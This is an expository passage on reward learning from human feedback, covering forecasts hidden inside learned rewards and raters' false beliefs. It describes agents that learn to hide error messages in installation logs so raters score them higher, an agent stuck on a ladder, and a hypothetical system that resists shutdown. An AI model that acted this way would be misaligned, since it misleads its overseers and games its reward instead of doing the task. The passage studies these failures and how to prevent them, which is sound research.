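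The ambiguity causes harm if the rater judges an answer by what she expects to happen after it. Suppose a user asks how to treat back pain, and the rater cares only about recovery, which is worth 10 to her. She thinks the chance of recovery is 30 per cent if the answer recommends exercise and 60 per cent if it recommends rest, but the true chances are the reverse. Her forecasts are therefore 3 for exercise and 6 for rest, and she picks rest about 95 per cent of the time. A pure reward model gives the two answers totals of $3 - V(\text{prompt})$ and $6 - V(\text{prompt})$, so training on it teaches the language model to recommend rest.

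Here the true end comes after the answer, when the patient has or has not recovered. If training continued until then, the last step would add the reward for the actual result and subtract the forecast. The expected total would be $3 + 6 - 3 = 6$ for exercise and $6 + 3 - 6 = 3$ for rest, each less $V(\text{prompt})$, so exercise would have the higher total. Because training stops at the end of the answer, no step subtracts the forecast.

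The literature on reward shaping contains the same warning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each transition removes the potential added by the previous one, so a potential left over in the last state can change which policy is best. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately accepts this bias in exchange for faster learning and relies on a later stage to recover the best policy. A developer who learns a reward from preferences has no such stage unless he builds one, and he may not know that the reward contains a forecast.

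The forecast may also change during training, because a rater who watches an agent improve will probably expect more of it later. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states the classical guarantee for a potential that stays the same over time. If the developer pools the rater's early and late answers, the model may add one forecast when the agent enters a state and subtract a different one when it leaves.

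Comparing answers to different prompts would provide different starts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends such comparisons because the two answers tend to differ more in quality and are therefore easier to label correctly. But these comparisons would not remove the forecast in the back-pain example. The developer could still choose a $\Phi$ that is 0 for every prompt and equal to $V$ at the end of every answer, without changing the result of any comparison. To find out what the rater expects to follow from an answer, the developer would also need segments that start where the answer ends and show what happened to the patient.

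## Mistaken beliefs about what the agent did

Showing the rater what happened to the patient would help only if she understood what she saw. The raters who approved of the simulated robot hand wanted it to grasp the ball and thought it had, but it was only in front of the ball.

A developer who models the raters' scores as bootstrapped returns would have to explain their approval by saying that they like hands in front of balls, or that they hoped something good would follow. Lang and Forré propose attributing the approval to the behaviour the raters believed they saw. If the developer knows they believed they saw a grasp, their approval is evidence that they value grasping, and he can reward real grasps from then on.

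### Judging a trajectory from what one saw

The formal model comes from Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Let $\tau$ be the trajectory that happened and $o$ what the rater saw of it, such as a video from one side or a log file. She considers the trajectories that might lie behind $o$, gives each a probability $B(\tau \mid o)$, and scores what she saw by its expected return:

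$$S(o) = \sum_\tau B(\tau \mid o)\, G(\tau)$$

She then chooses between two observations by the logistic rule. Her probabilities need not come from careful reasoning, and they may be badly wrong.

A developer who ignores this treats the evaluator's answers as judgments of the trajectories themselves. If a given trajectory always looks the same to her, he will learn from unlimited comparisons how she scores each trajectory's appearance, up to a constant. The agent he trains will maximise its average score $J_{\text{obs}}$ instead of its average true return $J$.

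The rater overrates some trajectories and underrates others. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which she overrates a policy's trajectories, counting zero for those she doesn't overrate, and let $E^-$ be the average amount by which she underrates them. Then for every policy

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

Suppose the policy that looks best and the policy that is best are each suboptimal by the other's standard. The best-looking policy then has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so the left side of the equation is larger for it, and its $E^+$ must be higher or its $E^-$ lower. Lang and colleagues call a rise in $E^+$ that comes with a better score *deceptive inflation*, and a fall in $E^-$ that comes with a worse true return *overjustification*. They prove that the best-looking policy must show at least one. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

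Overjustification is the less obvious failure, because it leaves the rater better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail. The adviser learns more about the work, but the two have no time left to plan the next steps.

### An installation log

One of their examples shows both failures. An agent installs graphics drivers on a user's computer and may then try to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics cards. The rater, who sees only the log, values the drivers at 1 and CUDA at 10. She values a failed attempt at −5, or −6 if the agent hid the error message by adding a short instruction to its command.

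If the log records the drivers and nothing about CUDA, the agent may have stopped there, for a return of 1, or hidden a failure, for a return of −5. A rater who thinks these equally likely gives the log their average, −2, but gives a log with an honest error message −4. The rater therefore scores a hidden failure higher than an admitted one, even though its actual return is lower.

The table gives the averages for two cases. In the first, CUDA installs successfully 50 per cent of the time, and the rater thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a silent log hides a failure. In the second, these figures are 10 per cent and 90 per cent.

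| What the agent does after the drivers | True return, 50% case | Score, 50% case | True return, 10% case | Score, 10% case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the 50 per cent case, the agent should try CUDA and log any error, but hiding errors scores higher. This is deceptive inflation, and it occurs whenever the rater's suspicion is below five sixths. In the 10 per cent case, the agent should stop, but that leaves a silent log, which this rater distrusts. To show that it isn't hiding anything, the agent instead makes an attempt that will probably fail. This is overjustification. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents with these numbers, the agents learned these policies.

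Making the rater more suspicious or more trusting of silent logs would not help in the 10 per cent case. Whatever she believes about them, hiding errors scores higher than stopping, because a hidden failure looks the same to her as stopping and a success looks better. Ordinary training therefore can't produce the right policy.

A rater who knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about the environment would avoid the problem. If the agent always tries CUDA and hides its errors, a silent log always means a hidden failure. A rater who knew this would score the silent log at −5, and the policy's average score would fall to its true return of 3. But training changes the policy, so a rater's suspicion may fit an earlier version of the agent rather than the current one.

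### When knowing the beliefs is enough

Lang and colleagues prove that if the developer does know the rater's probabilities and builds them into the choice model, he can recover her returns up to a constant and a remainder they call the *ambiguity*. It consists of every change to the returns that some reward function could produce and that, for each observation she might make, averages to zero under her probabilities for what the agent did.

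Some ambiguity remains in the CUDA example even if we know exactly what the rater believes, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors. If the rater thinks the two cases equally likely, her answers determine only their average worth, which is 10. Her answers are equally consistent with a worth of 0 for a success with honest logging and 20 for a success with hidden errors. In the 50 per cent case, an agent trained on those numbers would expect a return of 8 from hiding errors and −1.5 from logging them.

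In a second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and may then add NumPy, a package for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation normally leaves no message. The log is therefore the same whether the agent installed NumPy or stopped after Python, but here the developer can work out what each is worth. He knows from other logs how the rater scores doing nothing, failing to install NumPy after Python, and failing to install it without Python. Since rewards add up over states, stopping after Python must be worth

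$$\text{(failing after Python)} - \text{(failing without Python)} + \text{(doing nothing)}$$

He can use this, the rater's probabilities and her score for the ambiguous log to calculate the value of a silent installation. Assuming that one reward function applies to every trajectory gives him the information missing from the log.

Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater in four cases, two for each example. Ordinary training had failed in all four. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three, including the 10 per cent case with CUDA, where the theory still predicts ambiguity. They attribute the success in that case to luck. They also construct an example in which some returns that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than ignoring the rater's blind spots would.

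The developer will never know anyone's beliefs exactly. According to another of their theorems, if there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But an error of five percentage points matters much more when the rater thinks the good outcome is very unlikely. Suppose a silent NumPy installation is worth 5 more than stopping. If the rater gives it a 50 per cent chance, she will score the ambiguous log 2.5 higher than stopping. A developer who thinks she gave it 55 per cent will infer a worth of $2.5/0.55$, or about 4.5. If she gives it 5 per cent, she will score the log only 0.25 higher, and a developer who thinks she gave it 10 per cent will infer a worth of 2.5, half the true value.

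Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, derive bounds for a related problem, in which the errors are in the learning program's estimates of hidden states rather than in the rater's beliefs. These errors carry over into the reward.

### From trajectories to features

Lang and Forré replace probabilities over trajectories with beliefs about *features*, the properties of a trajectory that the rater cares about, because nobody who reads a log assigns probabilities to every possible history of the computer. Beliefs about features can also describe raters who see everything but misunderstand it, such as someone who reads a complete mathematical proof and can't tell whether it is correct.

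Number the features $i = 1, 2, \dots$ and let $R_i$ be the worth of feature $i$ to the rater. Let $\lambda_i(\tau)$ be the strength with which feature $i$ is really present in trajectory $\tau$, and let $\varepsilon_i(o)$ be the strength that she believes it has when she sees $o$. The true return and her score are then

$$G(\tau) = \sum_i \lambda_i(\tau)\, R_i, \qquad S(o) = \sum_i \varepsilon_i(o)\, R_i$$

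Both formulas use the same numbers $R_i$ for her values. The difference between $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ represents all her mistakes about what happened.

Suppose the developer knows both sets of strengths and all her scores. He looks for worths that reproduce the scores and uses them to calculate returns. Lang and Forré prove that what he still can't determine is

$$\text{Amb} = \Lambda(\ker \mathcal{E} \cap \mathcal{V})$$

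Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the table of believed strengths, with a row for each thing the rater saw and a column for each feature. Its *kernel*, $\ker \mathcal{E}$, contains every change to the worths that leaves all her scores the same. $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of worths the developer considers possible before seeing any feedback, and $\cap$ keeps only the changes in $\mathcal{V}$. $\Lambda$ is the table of true strengths, which converts each remaining change into a change in the returns of real trajectories. If all these changes in returns are zero, the feedback determines the returns, and Lang and Forré call the belief model *complete*.

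### A missed vulnerability

In one of their examples, a rater evaluates code written by an AI agent. Four features matter to her, and the table shows how strongly she believes each is present in five samples. The scores are for a rater to whom a vulnerability is worth −10, a syntax error −3, simplicity 1 and validity 4. (Lang and Forré give the strengths; the worths are for illustration.)

| Sample | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Score |
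|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 (really 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −6 |

Suppose the developer has only samples 1 to 4. Sample 4 contains a vulnerability, but the rater misses it. The first column of believed strengths is then all zeros, so changing the worth of a vulnerability from −10 to +10 doesn't change any score. Sample 4's true return is −6, but a worth of +10 would make it 14, and an agent trained on that return would put vulnerabilities into its code on purpose.

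Adding sample 5, in which the rater notices the vulnerability, removes the ambiguity. The rater believes that samples 4 and 5 differ only in the vulnerability, and her scores differ by 10, so the vulnerability must be worth −10. The developer can infer this even though the rater is still wrong about sample 4.

A developer who knew the true features but ignored her mistake would see two samples with identical features, one scored 4 and the other −6. The best fit gives both a score of −1, which implies that a vulnerability is worth −5. If she noticed only one vulnerability in ten, the same method would estimate that a vulnerability is worth −1. The estimated penalty shrinks as she notices a smaller share of vulnerabilities, even though she dislikes them just as much.

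Lang and Forré's main results assume that raters give numerical scores, but logistic comparisons would also be enough for these five samples. Comparing samples 4 and 5 gives the worth of a vulnerability, and the other worths follow in the same way. Without the misjudged sample, the developer could add 12 to the worths of vulnerabilities, syntax errors and simplicity, and subtract 24 from that of validity. This would lower all four remaining scores by 12, so the comparisons would stay the same even though vulnerabilities would now have a positive worth.

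Prior knowledge can take the place of missing samples by making $\mathcal{V}$ smaller. Lang and Forré also give a simplified version of the robot hand example, in which the hand moves around a two-by-two grid that contains a button, and the rater wants it to press the button. She watches from below, so she can see which column the hand is in but not which row. Even if the developer knows that only presses can earn a reward, he can't tell what a press is worth in each position, because two positions that mirror each other look the same to her. If he also assumes that she doesn't care which way round the scene is, only three positions differ: on the button, beside it and diagonally opposite. Some recordings of presses could only come from the diagonal position, so he can learn what a press is worth there and use that to work out the other two.

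### Whether anyone knows the rater's beliefs

All these repairs require the developer to know the table of believed strengths, which the feedback does not provide. The rater gave sample 4 a score of 4. She may have missed the vulnerability, or noticed it and not minded. If the developer may choose $\varepsilon$ freely, both explanations fit the score, and he faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of inferring what someone wants without knowing how that person reasons. Asking her whether she noticed the vulnerability would help with this sample, but the developer can ask only if he already knows about it.

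Lang and Forré point out that some belief model always fits. One such model has a single feature, "goodness", whose true strength in each trajectory is the return and whose believed strength is the score. This model is useless, because writing it down requires already knowing the returns. Their approach is worthwhile only if finding out which features people notice is easier than finding out what they want.

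That seems plausible for the installation log, because a developer can see which messages the log leaves out and reasonably guess how suspicious a user would be. It is harder for larger tasks. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that belief states specified by hand do not transfer to the open-ended tasks that language-model agents carry out. A developer could also try to learn the beliefs from behaviour, but that has its own problems.

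### A model that covers the true one

Lang and Forré offer a weaker condition. The developer may use the wrong features, as long as his model *covers* the true one. If hats mark the parts of his model, this means that for every set of worths $R$ in $\mathcal{V}$ there is some $\hat R$ in $\hat{\mathcal{V}}$ with

$$\hat\Lambda \hat R = \Lambda R \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{\mathcal{E}} \hat R = \mathcal{E} R$$

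In other words, a single set of worths for his features can reproduce both the true returns and the rater's scores. If his model is also complete, any worths that fit the scores will give the true returns. They can differ from the set that fits both only in ways that don't affect the scores, and in a complete model such differences don't affect the returns either.

Suppose the developer lists two kinds of vulnerability where the rater thinks only of vulnerabilities in general. His model covers hers if, for each sample, the strengths he lists for the two kinds add up to the true strength of her single feature, and the strengths he thinks she noticed add up to the strength she believed. A covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and here the finer list needs more evidence. If the rater has only ever noticed one kind, the developer can't tell how she values the other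 unless he assumes that she dislikes both equally.

### Beliefs from a language model's activations

Covering matters because it might let the developer avoid listing the features. Lang and Forré propose taking the features from the internal activations of a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. Other researchers have found that they can often read human concepts from these activations with simple linear formulas. If that holds for everything the rater cares about, the activations could serve as the developer's features.

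The procedure needs two versions of the model. One receives the whole trajectory, and its activations represent the true strengths. The other receives what the rater saw, and its activations should represent what she believed. The developer trains a linear formula to predict her feedback from the second version's activations, then applies the same formula to the first version's activations to calculate returns.

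Getting the second version right is what Lang and Forré call the most speculative part. They suggest three ways to do it:

- If the rater's only problem is that she can't see everything, the developer can use the same model and show it only what she saw.
- If she also misunderstands things, he can instruct the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or train it further to do so.
- He can use an earlier, less capable stage of the model's training, in the hope that it misses what she misses.

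The simplest version is close to ordinary reward learning, except that the reward model is given the log instead of the full trajectory during training. In the CUDA example, it could learn from accurate error messages that failures are bad, and later recognise a failure that the log didn't show. For this to work, its activations must represent hidden failures in the same way as visible ones. When the log doesn't show whether something failed, they must represent something between failure and success that matches how strongly the rater suspects a failure. The earlier-stage method has a different weakness, which is that the weaker model may not make the same mistakes as the rater. For example, it might notice the vulnerability in sample 4 and miss the one in sample 5.

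Completeness is also required. The rater need not understand everything, but she must sometimes notice each kind of problem that can occur. If thousands of activations replace the four features, the developer needs feedback on a wide variety of behaviour. Comparisons create a further difficulty because they determine the scores only up to an added constant. As the code samples showed, this can change how much individual features are worth. Lang and Forré leave it to experiments to measure how much harm this does in practice.

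They published the proposal without experiments and called for tests, for instance on simulated raters with known beliefs. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, later compared six language models with 391 people in the UK who had updated their opinions on three topics after reading Reddit comments. Each model had to simulate a person from a description of their demographics and personality. All six failed to reproduce people's initial opinions, and when they started from opinions they had generated themselves, they did not update them as people did. The models changed their stance more often than people, but by smaller amounts. These results are discouraging for the proposal's idea of instructing a model to think like an evaluator. However, the study tested opinions on debated topics rather than beliefs about what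 a robot hand did, and it measured the models' answers, while the proposal depends on their activations.

A more explicit model of beliefs may do better. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a simulated person with a probabilistic network of related beliefs. A language model rated how human the participants seemed in conversations about a disputed claim. It gave this simulator 81 out of 100, real people 80, and two simulators without the network about 64. But the simulator's beliefs differed from those of real people almost as much as the other two simulators' did, with an error of 0.143 compared with 0.145 for both alternatives. A developer who wants to correct a rater's mistakes needs an accurate model of the rater's beliefs more than a realistic imitation of the rater.

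## What happens when beliefs are learned as values

When a rater discovers that she was wrong about something, she will start giving different answers, but a reward function already fitted to her old answers stays the same. It contains her old belief as a number attached to some state or action. Nothing marks that number as a guess about the world, so the agent keeps acting on the belief after she has dropped it.

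### An unsafe bridge

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut over a bridge, which takes 3 minutes, or go the long way round, which takes 6. Arriving is worth 10 to the rater and each minute costs 1, so the long way is worth 4. If the bridge collapses, the whole trip is worth −20. With a chance $p$ of collapse, the shortcut is worth

$$(1-p)(10-3) + p(-20) = 7 - 27p.$$

The rater thinks the chance is 50 per cent, so she scores the shortcut at −6.5 and prefers the long way. The true chance is 1 per cent, which makes the shortcut worth 6.73.

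The developer knows the true chance and assumes that she knows it too. By his calculation she should score the shortcut 2.73 points above the long way, but she scores it 10.5 points below. He can explain this only by supposing that she dislikes the shortcut itself, to the extent of 13.23 points. A robot trained on that reward scores the shortcut at $6.73 - 13.23 = -6.5$. It always goes the long way and loses 2.73 points on every trip. (With a gap of 10.5, the logistic rule has her choosing the shortcut about once in 36,000 comparisons, so in practice the developer would learn only that the dislike is large. Any dislike above 2.73 leads to the same route.)

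Suppose other vehicles then cross the bridge safely. The rater would switch to the shortcut once she put the risk of collapse below 3/27, or about 11 per cent. If she follows Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of a collapse at $1/(n+2)$ after $n$ safe crossings, she starts at 50 per cent and reaches 10 per cent after eight crossings. The robot never switches, and would score the shortcut at $7 - 13.23 = -6.23$ even if engineers built a new bridge that could not collapse. The developer would have to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward, and part of the penalty would remain if he pooled the new comparisons with the old ones.

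The opposite mistake leads to a larger loss. If the rater thinks the risk is 1 per cent when it is 50 per cent, the developer infers that she likes the shortcut by 13.23 points. The robot then keeps crossing a bridge that collapses half the time, and it loses an average of 10.5 points a trip compared with the long way.

The developer's choice of what the reward can depend on determines where the error ends up. Suppose he doesn't let the reward depend on the route, and already knows how much she values arrival and time. He can then explain her answers only through the value she places on a collapse, which he estimates at −1,343 instead of −20. A robot with this reward still responds to evidence, since it will cross once the risk falls below 0.22 per cent, but it will be far too cautious on every other bridge as well.

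### Means and ends

The bridge causes trouble because the rater is wrong about it. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy show that the result can be at least as bad when the rater is right about everything. They start with a person who picks vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, a helpful assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. Even if she is right that vegetables are healthy, the assistant can wrongly conclude that she values them for their own sake.

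They call this mistake *conflation* and define it for agents that aim for the highest average reward per step. Let $r_*$ be the best average that any policy can achieve, and let $V_*(s)$ be the total of $r - r_*$ that one should expect from state $s$ under the best policy. A learned reward $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if there are numbers $c > 0$, $k$ and $\beta$, with $0 < \beta \le 1$, such that

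$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\, r + \beta\, V_*.$$

The learned reward is then a mixture of what the rater wants and what leads to it. The constants $c$ and $k$ rescale and shift the reward, which does not change how policies compare. The number $\beta$ is the degree of conflation and equals 1 when the learned reward is the value function.

The main example has three states. In the *common state*, which has a reward of 0, the agent can stay or try to move on, and each attempt succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. If it succeeds, it reaches the *instrumental goal*, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or move to the *terminal goal*, where it receives a large reward $M$ and then has to return to the common state. The best policy is to keep moving, and the worst is to move to the instrumental goal and stay there, which gives an average reward of −1.

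With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/15$, an agent that keeps moving needs 17 steps for a typical round, 15 of them in the common state, and earns $(20 - 1)/17 = 1.12$ per step. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 16.76 and the terminal goal 18.88. The table shows mixtures of these values and the true rewards in different proportions.

| Degree of conflation | Learned reward, instrumental goal | Learned reward, terminal goal | Learned average, moving | Learned average, staying | True average of the policy the agent learns |
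|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | 1.12 | −1 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 19.89 | 1.22 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| 0.2 | 2.55 | 19.78 | 1.31 | 2.55 | −1 |
| 1 | 16.76 | 18.88 | 2.10 | 16.76 | −1 |

The agent still behaves perfectly at a degree of 0.1 but adopts the worst possible policy at 0.2, with the switch at about 0.126. The terminal goal has by far the highest learned reward at that point, but the agent can collect it only once in 17 steps, while it can collect the instrumental goal's smaller reward at every step.

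According to the paper's first theorem, no degree of conflation is small enough to be safe in general. For any positive degree $\beta$, the agent ends up with an average of −1 if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. The proof assumes $\epsilon < \beta/3$ and $M > 9/\beta^2$, which for a $\beta$ of 0.3 per cent means a terminal reward above a million, but a much smaller reward is sufficient. An exact calculation puts the switch at a $\beta$ of roughly $\epsilon + 1/M$, which is 0.2 per cent when $M = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 1/1{,}000$, so a $\beta$ of 0.3 per cent is above the threshold.

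In that last case, the instrumental goal has a value of about 997, so adding 0.3 per cent of it raises the learned reward there from −1 to about 2. This change of about 3 is slight compared with the terminal reward of 1,000, but large compared with the average of about 1 per step that the best policy earns.

The theorem covers only this example. The paper suggests that conflation is dangerous more generally when states with a high reward are hard to revisit and some states with a high value are easy to revisit but have a reward well below average. The grid in Marklund and Van Roy's simulations had neither property, because the robot could stay at its goal. The goal had the highest reward and the highest value, so any mixture of the two would have sent the robot there and kept it there.

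### Correct answers and the wrong reward

Even good data can leave the degree of conflation high. The paper's second theorem, mentioned earlier, shows that a developer who fits partial returns to unlimited comparisons of single steps from a common state learns the value function plus a constant, which is a degree of 1. The true reward cancels out of each comparison because both steps earn the reward of the same starting state.

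A third theorem shows that, in the three-state example, a reward learned in this way always produces the worst policy if $M$ is larger than $(1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2)/(1-\epsilon^2)$. With $\epsilon = 1/15$, any terminal reward $M$ above 1.08 is enough. This result doesn't require the extreme numbers of the first theorem, because the conflation is complete.

The rater in these theorems has no false beliefs. She knows the transition dynamics, expects the agent to act as well as possible, and has the correct value for every state. When $M$ is 20 and she is asked whether the agent should stay at the instrumental goal or move on, she chooses moving on 89 times in 100. The learned reward is also higher at the terminal goal than at the instrumental one. The agent still stays at the instrumental goal because moving on also means going back to the common state, where it would collect no reward for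 about 15 steps. Potential shaping with the same value function would have subtracted the value of the previous state at each step, so the agent would have gained nothing by staying still.

Educating the rater would therefore help with the bridge but not here. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, since the theorem already assumes an unlimited number, but longer clips would. For example, in two 17-step clips that start at the instrumental goal, the agent either stays there or makes a full round. The rater scores staying at −0.24 and the full round at 35.76, while a model that uses the values as rewards predicts 285 and 36. Her preference for the full round would contradict the model. The paper says that with longer clips the standard method learns a blend of reward and value, and that severe misalignment still follows, but it proves this misalignment only for single steps.

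### The agent on the ladder

An earlier experiment with Atari games produced a result that looks much like the three-state example. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games using recordings of expert play and rewards learned from comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. To test the learned rewards, they froze the reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did far worse than agents whose reward model had kept learning alongside them. The reward predicted by the frozen models rose while the game scores fell sharply.

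In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes a video in which the learned reward is high as one of these agents climbs the ladder, and the agent then stays on the top rung for good. The conditions match the theory, because the agent can finish the level only once but can stand on the ladder indefinitely. In Private Eye, an agent moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding and did not jump up to catch him.

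These cases show how an agent behaves when it is rewarded for a means, but they are weaker evidence that the reward came from a rater's expectations. Most of the comparisons in the study came from a program that chose between clips using the game's own score and had no expectations. The frozen model for Montezuma's Revenge was very probably trained on the program's answers, since Ibarz and colleagues froze models from successful runs and human feedback had failed in that game. The model may have learned to reward climbing the ladder simply because climbing and scoring tended to occur close together.

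The study's human raters provide more direct evidence. These contractors were instructed to judge only what they could see in the clip, but they still preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. Ibarz and colleagues had hoped that this would encourage exploration, but it created what they call "reward pits", in which agents got stuck repeating useless behaviour. Human labels gave clearly worse results than the program's labels in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, though attempts to reward progress were only part of the reason. In Montezuma's Revenge, the raters also penalised the character's death, which the game's score ignores, and a few labelling errors did a lot of damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* also cites a 2015 study by Mark Ho and colleagues, in which people's feedback often reflected how good an action was compared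 with the best one available. Treating that feedback as immediate reward could give an agent reason to remain in states with no reward.

Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation of this kind only when they froze the reward model. When raters kept comparing clips during training, they could mark down the useless behaviour as soon as it became common. This is encouraging, and these continued comparisons are the closest thing to new evidence that a learned reward can receive. But the correction depends on the rater recognising the behaviour as useless, and an agent standing at the top of a ladder may well seem to be making progress in a clip of less than two seconds.

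The paper's two more worrying cases are hypothetical. One is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often asks patients to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer. If the developer learns a reward function from comparisons of therapists' transcripts, that function will probably reward each short success. A cured patient stops coming, so the program could get more reward by arranging short successes indefinitely. In the other case, people want a system to shut down, and the learned function rewards steps towards shutting down. The system might then stay on to keep taking those steps. The paper also lists real failures of the same form in which programmers wrote the reward by hand, including a simulated boat that circled through the same targets without finishing its lap and a simulated bicycle that rode around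 its destination.

### Reasons to reward progress anyway

Programmers keep writing such rewards because they work. An agent rewarded only at the end of a long task may never reach the end by chance, and so never learn anything. With rewards along the way, it can learn sooner whether it is on the right track. In Beamrider, human labels gave better results than labels based on the true score, and Ibarz and colleagues think this is probably because the raters were implicitly rewarding progress, as Christiano and colleagues' raters had done in Enduro. Animals may have evolved similar rewards. Biologists use this idea to explain why animals want food and play for their own sake, although both are only means to reproduction.

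Some rewards that contain a forecast do not mislead the agent. Potential shaping leaves the best policies unchanged. Using the optimal advantage as the reward also leaves them unchanged, but using an approximation of it may not. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* reports that, in a 2024 study by Knox and colleagues, agents did poorly on a set of tasks with definite endings when the learned reward only approximated the optimal advantage.

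Keeping the rater's beliefs in the reward can also be worthwhile when she knows more than the agent does. Suppose the bridge really has an even chance of collapsing, but the robot's model puts the risk at 1 per cent. A reward that penalises the shortcut then saves 10.5 points a trip. A developer who removed her belief and relied on the robot's model would send the robot over the bridge.

How much this matters depends on the task. Marklund and Van Roy point out that people build AI systems partly to make decisions that people cannot make well themselves. For those decisions, the rater's forecast is the part of her judgment least worth preserving. Even where she does know best, the developer would do better to give the robot her estimate of the risk as an estimate, which it could then combine with what it observes. The eight safe crossings would then lower the robot's estimate of the risk.

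### Small errors about the rater

In the bridge example, the developer misjudged the rater's belief about the risk by 49 percentage points. If she had put the risk at 2 per cent while he assumed 1, he would have inferred a dislike of only $0.01 \times 27 = 0.27$ points, and the robot would have taken the shortcut. Two papers examine whether small errors about a person are generally this harmless. Both cover inferring rewards from people's actions, which requires a model of how people act on their wants and beliefs.

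Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first show, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, that when actions can vary continuously, a person's true behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the developer's model in every state and the developer can still infer a badly wrong reward. In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the unknown reward parameter lies in the same range. The developer sees her choose 1 and infers a parameter near 1. The parameter is actually near 0. Only when it is near 0 does she have an odd fondness for a tiny range of numbers around 1. Because this range is so narrow, her behaviour hardly differs from the model overall, but the one observation happens to fall inside it.

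They consider this construction too contrived to matter much in practice, and go on to prove a more hopeful result. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. Let $D$ be the average difference between the person's actual choice probabilities and those in the developer's model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence over the states she visits. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D.$$

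The constant $c$ comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. The assumption rules out odd preferences like the one above, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates it. They also assume that the data fit only one reward function.

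For a person with false beliefs about the dynamics, they bound $D$ by

$$D \le \frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P,$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\Delta_P$ is the largest gap between the probabilities she believes in and those the developer assumes, added up over the possible next states. So the bound on the squared error in the reward shrinks in proportion to the error about her beliefs. It can be a very loose bound. In their own grid experiments there were five actions, the candidate rewards went up to 4 and the discount factor was 0.98, which makes the fraction 100,000. An error of one percentage point about a two-way chance gives a $\Delta_P$ of 0.02 and allows $D$ to be as large as 2,000.

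The errors they measured were far smaller than that. In one experiment, simulated people underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and the error in the inferred reward rose gradually with the size of the misjudgment. In another, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft down to a landing pad. They tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate them, then inferred the pad's position from that policy's behaviour, using models of the player that ranged from near-perfect play to the imitation itself. The inference was better the closer the model was to the imitation. But in each experiment the developer had to infer only one number, the worth of the goal or the position of the pad, and knew everything else about the reward, so there were few ways for a mistaken belief to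 distort the inferred reward.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, allow the reward to take any form and reach a much bleaker result. They measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently they rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 for most pairs chosen at random. They prove that if the developer is wrong by any amount about the dynamics a person has in mind, or about her discount factor, he cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. An error about how noisy her choices are does no harm.

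A bridge with higher stakes shows how a tiny error can matter so much. Suppose a safe crossing is worth 100 to the rater and a collapse −4,900, and she puts the risk at 2 per cent. Crossing is then worth $98 - 98 = 0$ to her, so she doesn't care whether the robot crosses or stays at home. The true risk is 1 per cent. A developer who thinks she believes that figure concludes that crossing is worth nothing, when it is worth $99 - 49 = 50$. If both stakes were ten times as large, she would still be indifferent and the developer would be wrong by 500. If the original stakes had the opposite signs, crossing would be worth −50.

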